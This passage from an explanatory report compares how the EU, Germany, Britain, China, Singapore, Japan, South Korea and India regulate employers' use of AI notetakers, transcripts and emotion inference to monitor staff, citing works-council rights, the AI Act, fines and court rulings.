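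If the two sides cannot agree, either can go to a conciliation board, which has equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair. The board's decision replaces their agreement, so the council cannot block the software indefinitely, but it can delay it and bargain over its settings. Since 2021 the law has also entitled the council to an outside expert when it must assess AI. The resulting works agreement binds the employer, so a clause that bans the use of transcripts in performance reviews gives the engineer a right she can enforce, unlike a manager's promise.

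Two rulings show how the rule works for office software. In 2022 the Federal Labour Court held that Microsoft 365 was a matter for a company's central works council instead of its local ones, because one administrator could monitor staff at every site. In January 2024 the Hamburg labour court rejected a works council's attempt to stop employees from using ChatGPT. The employees used it in a browser through their own accounts, so the employer could not see what they typed. A company that buys its own version, with logs an administrator can search, would probably need the works council's agreement.

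The EU's Court of Justice confirmed in December 2024 that a works agreement cannot lower the GDPR's standards. In that case, a company had loaded staff data into the personnel software Workday for testing, including details that its works agreement did not cover. An employee sued and eventually received €200.

German criminal law also restricts recording. Section 201 of the Criminal Code punishes anyone who records another person's private speech without authority, or who uses or passes on such a recording, with a fine or up to three years in prison. One participant's agreement does not cover the others, so a manager who secretly records her own video call commits an offence, although US federal law would allow the recording. It is less clear how the section applies to software that transcribes speech without storing the audio. An employer can therefore need everyone's permission under criminal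 law but be unable to rely on it under the GDPR. The safest course is to ask everyone, let people decline without giving reasons, and justify the processing on another legal basis under the GDPR.

These rules partly explain why nearly all the German professionals in Cardon and colleagues' interviews mentioned European law. But a workplace has a works council only if its employees elect one, and fewer than half of Germany's private-sector employees work somewhere that has one.

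### The EU's ban on emotion inference

The EU's AI Act of 2024 bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban took effect on 2 February 2025. Since August 2025, authorities have been able to fine violators up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

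Whether the ban covers text depends on how one reads two articles together. The article that contains the ban refers simply to systems that "infer emotions". Another article defines an emotion recognition system as one that uses biometric data, meaning data about physical or behavioural characteristics such as a face, a voice or a way of typing. The *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* apply this definition to the ban, so under the Commission's reading the ban does not cover written text. The table gives the Commission's view of several uses.

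| Use | Commission's view |
|---|---|
| Detecting call-centre agents' anger from voice or webcam | Banned |
| Following a team's emotional tone from voices and faces in video calls | Banned, even to prevent conflict |
| Inferring emotion from typing rhythm | Banned |
| Inferring emotion from written text | Outside the ban |
| Detecting anger in customers' voices | Outside the ban |
| Training an employee with voice analysis that personnel staff never see | Allowed if it cannot affect the employee's position |
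| Looking for burnout or depression among staff | Banned |
| Detecting a driver's fatigue | Outside the ban, because fatigue is a physical state |

Under this distinction, an employer may not use software to detect anger in an employee's voice during a meeting, but may use it to rate her emails as angry. Transcripts are less clear. The model that rates a transcript processes only words, so the Commission's reasoning suggests that it is outside the ban, but those words came from a recording of her voice. A company could avoid the doubt by not rating employees' emotions at all. *Prohibited practices*, by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, notes that the Commission's guidelines are not binding. A court could therefore decide that the ban also covers text.

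The Commission regards concluding that an employee is happy as emotion recognition, but not simply counting how often a newsreader smiles. The Japanese supermarket system that rates smiles and tone of voice might therefore be legal in Europe if it only measured expressions, but illegal if it inferred how staff felt.

The medical and safety exceptions are narrow. Medical use means therapy with certified medical devices, or help for people with conditions such as autism. Safety means protecting life and health, not preventing theft or fraud. The Commission also rejects general monitoring of stress, so a company cannot justify reading employees' moods by saying it is for their own good. The Commission's allowance for private training separates development from evaluation, as the call-centre experiment described earlier did.

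### Employment systems and the new date of December 2027

The AI Act does not ban other forms of AI monitoring, but it classes systems intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour as high-risk. Suppliers of such systems must manage risks, keep records and design for human oversight. Employers must use the systems as instructed and put competent people in charge of them. They must also tell affected workers and their representatives before using such a system, but workers have no right to refuse it under this duty (European Union, 2024). National consultation rights still apply, according to the European Commission's *Recital 92*.

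Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), these duties apply to high-risk employment systems from 2 December 2027. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, confirms that date. The duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in July 2026, partly because the technical standards that companies need were late.

The amended law also exempts a private employer's system from these duties if it was on the market before December 2027, unless its design changes significantly after that date. A product that scores talk time today could therefore stay exempt for years. But suppliers update such software constantly, and regulators will have to decide when a new language model in an old product counts as a significant change.

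Whether an AI notetaker is high-risk depends on its use. According to Faegre Drinker (2026), the Commission's 2026 draft guidelines treat tools for monitoring or evaluating performance as high-risk but allow routine tools with little effect on people to fall outside that category. A system that profiles individuals, for example by scoring their reliability or behaviour, cannot use the Act's exemption for low-risk tools. Having a manager sign the final decision does not exempt a system either. DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* explains that a system can be high-risk if its output heavily influences how the employer evaluates workers.

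Software that only writes minutes would therefore probably not count as high-risk under the Act, but adding an engagement score for each employee probably would make it high-risk. The manager's search of ordinary minutes for the engineer's name is harder to classify. The supplier never intended that use, but an employer that uses a tool for a high-risk purpose can take on the supplier's duties under the Act. In the meantime, the GDPR still applies to both the supplier and the employer.

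### Britain and recent fines

Britain kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU. In guidance on monitoring workers published in October 2023, the privacy regulator advises that consent is rarely a suitable basis for monitoring because employers hold power over workers. It asks employers to choose the least intrusive means, explain the monitoring in terms workers understand, and seek the views of workers or their representatives unless there is a good reason not to. It accepts secret monitoring only in exceptional cases, such as suspected crime. Regulations from 2018 let businesses intercept messages on their own systems for purposes such as checking compliance, if they make reasonable efforts to inform users.

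Employees in Britain now have somewhat less formal legal protection than those in Germany. The AI Act does not apply to purely British workplaces, so Britain has no specific ban on emotion inference at work, although the regulator warned in 2022 that the technology was immature and could discriminate. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 also loosened the restrictions on fully automated decisions, but kept the right to human review.

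In its best-known recent action against workplace monitoring, the UK Information Commissioner's Office ordered Serco Leisure and associated trusts in February 2024 to stop using face and fingerprint scans to record the attendance of more than 2,000 staff at 38 leisure centres. Serco had not shown why swipe cards would not work, and it had not offered staff a real alternative to the scans. An employer that creates voiceprints to identify speakers in its transcripts could face the same two objections.

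Two decisions in the EU are more relevant to office communication. In December 2024 the French regulator fined a property company €40,000 for continuously filming staff with sound, taking regular screenshots and counting periods without mouse or keyboard activity as time not worked. The regulator objected that people also work in meetings and on the telephone, so the measurement was unreliable as well as intrusive. In April 2025 the Italian regulator fined the Lombardy region €50,000, partly for keeping metadata about staff emails for 90 days without the union agreement that Italian law requires, a breach that did not depend on anyone reading the emails.

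Both fines are small compared with the €35.3 million H&M paid in Germany in 2020. They suggest that European regulators enforce these rules against ordinary employers, but that the financial risk for a medium-sized company is modest.

### China

China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, allows employers to process some staff information without consent. Article 13 lists consent as one of several legal bases. Another covers information that an employer needs to manage staff under lawfully adopted labour rules and lawfully signed collective contracts. Guides to recording meetings abroad often incorrectly list consent as a requirement in all cases in China.

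Article 4 of China's Labour Contract Law requires employers to discuss rules that directly affect employees' vital interests with all staff or a workers' congress, negotiate them with the union or employee representatives, and then publish them. A monitoring policy emailed from a head office abroad may not meet these conditions. Lawyers also disagree about whether an employer needs both labour rules and a collective contract, which many private companies lack. Unlike a German works council, the representatives have no clear veto, and in most companies the employer makes the final decision.

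The monitoring must also be necessary, and the employer must tell employees its purpose, its method and how long the data will be kept. Voiceprints and other biometric data are classed as "sensitive", so using them generally requires separate, specific consent as well as a strict need. Sending data to another company or abroad can also require separate consent, although rules from March 2024 relaxed the export procedures for staff data that multinationals need to manage people across borders. Ordinary monitoring under properly adopted rules can proceed without consent, but some of the features that AI adds may require it.

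Chinese courts have often been sympathetic to employers. In one widely reported case, an employee in Shenzhen objected to a camera above his desk and put up umbrellas to block it. The company dismissed him after warnings, and the courts upheld the dismissal because they saw the camera as a normal exercise of management. The case concerned video in an open office, so it is only a rough guide to how courts would treat monitoring of private chat, which the Civil Code protects more specifically. Chinese courts also frequently accept as evidence recordings that one participant made in secret, unless the method seriously violated somebody's rights.

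### Singapore

Singapore's Personal Data Protection Act of 2012 generally requires consent, but it lets an employer collect and use personal data without consent if this is reasonable for managing or ending an employment relationship. The regulator's guidelines give monitoring of how employees use the company's computer network as an example. The employer must still notify employees of the purpose and, if they ask, name someone who can answer their questions. The purpose must also be one that a reasonable person would consider appropriate.

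A second exception is even more useful to employers. It lets them use data without consent, and without the same duty to notify, for an "evaluative purpose", which includes deciding whether somebody is suitable for promotion or should keep their job. The engineer's manager could argue that searching the minutes for her performance review served an evaluative purpose. The engineer could reply that the search was unreasonable, but her position would be weaker than in Germany. She would also have no right to see opinions that the company keeps only for evaluation.

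Singapore has no equivalent of the works council's right of consent. The regulator's published decisions mostly concern leaked or poorly secured data, and few court cases deal with employers reading staff email. In 2022 the Court of Appeal made it easier for individuals to sue by accepting that emotional distress can count as damage under the Personal Data Protection Act.

### Japan

Japan's Act on the Protection of Personal Information does not generally require consent to collect ordinary personal data. An employer must specify the purpose, either notify people of it or publish it, and get their consent before using the data beyond that purpose. The employer also needs consent to collect sensitive information, such as medical history, and usually to pass data to an outside company, unless that company only processes it on the employer's behalf. A notetaker supplier that trains its own models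 on the recordings may not fit that exception.

The Personal Information Protection Commission's guidance on monitoring advises employers to state the purpose in internal rules, name a person responsible, set out how the monitoring works, and check that managers follow the rules. It also considers it desirable for employers to notify the union and consult it where necessary. An employer with ten or more staff that puts monitoring into its formal work rules must hear the views of a majority union or an employee representative, but does not have to follow them.

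The leading court decision in Japan is from 2001. An employee in Tokyo wrote an email to her husband criticising her manager and sent it to the manager by mistake. The manager then began to read her messages. The Tokyo District Court recognised that private email at work has some protection, though less than telephone calls, and asked whether the monitoring went beyond what society would accept, given its purpose and method. It ruled against the employee, partly because she had used the company's system heavily for private messages. The court indicated that reading email out of curiosity, or without any responsibility for supervision, could be unlawful. This test gives employers more room than Bărbulescu does, since the employee lost even though the manager had no policy and gave no warning.

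### South Korea

South Korea has some of the strictest rules in Asia on recording live conversations. Under the Protection of Communications Secrets Act, recording a private conversation between other people can lead to up to ten years in prison. Participants may record their own conversations, but the Supreme Court held in 2002 that an outsider who records a telephone call needs the consent of both speakers. An AI notetaker that stays in a meeting after its owner leaves could therefore break the law, and its supplier might count as an outsider even while the owner is present. In January 2024, the Supreme Court refused to admit even a recording of a teacher that a parent had made by hiding a device in a child's schoolbag.

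Stored messages have less protection under that Act, because the Supreme Court defines interception as covering only communications in progress, but other laws still apply. In 2009 the court cleared a company president who had ordered a search of an employee's hard drive. He specifically suspected the employee of diverting business, and he used keywords to limit the search to relevant messages. Scanning everybody's chat every hour involves neither a specific suspicion nor a limited search, so the decision does little to justify it.

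South Korea relies more on consent than Japan does for personal data in general. But its Personal Information Protection Act also lets an employer use data without consent if it needs the data for the employment contract, or for a legitimate interest that clearly outweighs the employee's rights. Biometric identification normally needs separate consent. Employees may also refuse a fully automated decision that seriously affects their rights, or ask for an explanation.

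In South Korea, workplaces with 30 or more employees must have a labour-management council, and the employer has to consult it before installing equipment to monitor workers. This is weaker than the German rule, which requires agreement, but failing to consult can count against the employer in court. In 2023 the Supreme Court ruled on a case in which union members had put plastic bags over new cameras at a vehicle factory. It held that covering the cameras that filmed people at work could be justified, because the company had installed them without the workers' consent. The employee in Shenzhen who used umbrellas to shield himself from cameras, by contrast, lost his job.

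### India

India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 gives employers broad permission to use personal data without consent. Section 7 allows this "for the purposes of employment", or to protect the employer from loss or liability, such as from corporate espionage or leaked trade secrets. Reading work email to find a leak clearly qualifies. It is debatable whether an engagement score is necessary for employment, but the section contains no balancing test like the GDPR's.

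Employees also lose other rights when the employer relies on this section. The Act requires employers to give notice when they ask for consent, and gives rights of access and correction to people who have consented. An engineer who was monitored without her consent might therefore be unable to demand the transcript that her manager quoted. An Indian company that asks for consent takes on more duties. The Act also does not require employers to consult employee representatives.

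Most of this is not yet in force. Under rules from November 2025, the main duties begin in May 2027. Until then, employers follow older rules under the Information Technology Act, which require written consent for sensitive data such as biometric and health information but give ordinary email and chat little protection.

India's Supreme Court recognised privacy as a fundamental right in 2017, mainly as a protection against the state. Few reported rulings deal with private employers reading staff messages. Indian courts are fairly willing to admit secret recordings. In July 2025 the Supreme Court allowed a husband to use secret recordings of his calls with his wife in a divorce case, which suggests that an employee might also be able to use a secret recording of her manager.

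### Written law and enforcement

The table covers ordinary monitoring by a private employer. Voiceprints and health data usually need more.

| Jurisdiction | Employee's consent | Notice and consultation | Email, chat and recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Rarely a valid basis | Detailed notice, consultation under national law | Six Bărbulescu factors |
| Germany | Rarely valid for data, but needed to record speech | Works council must agree, where one exists | Secret recording of private speech is a crime |
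| Britain | Rarely a valid basis | Notice, and workers' views where possible | Monitoring of own systems allowed for set purposes |
| China | Not needed under properly adopted labour rules | Notice, and discussion of the rules with staff | Courts often defer to management |
| Singapore | Not needed if reasonable for managing staff | Notice, with an exception for evaluation | Few rulings |
| Japan | Not generally needed | Notice of purpose, consultation advised | Allowed within socially acceptable limits |
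| South Korea | Often used, but other bases exist | Consultation in workplaces with 30 or more staff | Recording other people's conversations is a crime |
| India | Not needed for employment purposes | No notice duty without a request for consent | Few rulings, main Act due in May 2027 |

Employee privacy law is not consistently stricter in Europe than in Asia. South Korea punishes recording other people's conversations more severely than Germany does, and on paper China asks employers to discuss new rules with staff more formally than Britain does.

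How employees experience the law may matter more than what it says. When an employer in China skips the discussion of its labour rules, the omission usually comes to light only if somebody challenges a dismissal, because the authorities have concentrated on consumer apps and data exports. In Singapore and Japan, regulators rarely examine ordinary supervision, so an employee who wants to test whether it is reasonable must generally sue her employer.

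Employees in Europe can also find their rights hard to use. Bărbulescu waited ten years after his dismissal for the final judgment, and the court decided that ruling in his favour was sufficient redress for his distress, according to Romania Insider's *Human rights court rules in favor of Romanian fired for private chats* (2017). In Germany, the Federal Labour Court held in 2023 that an employer could use footage from an openly visible camera to prove deliberate misconduct, even if the filming broke data protection rules. An employer that records too much may therefore owe a fine or a few hundred euros and still win the dismissal case. The ban on emotion inference carries much larger penalties, but the Future of Privacy Forum describes its enforcement as highly fragmented among national authorities.

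Works councils depend less on regulators because they act before the employer starts using the software and their members know the workplace. A council that insists on deleting transcripts after 30 days may help employees more than a right to sue over the transcripts years later.
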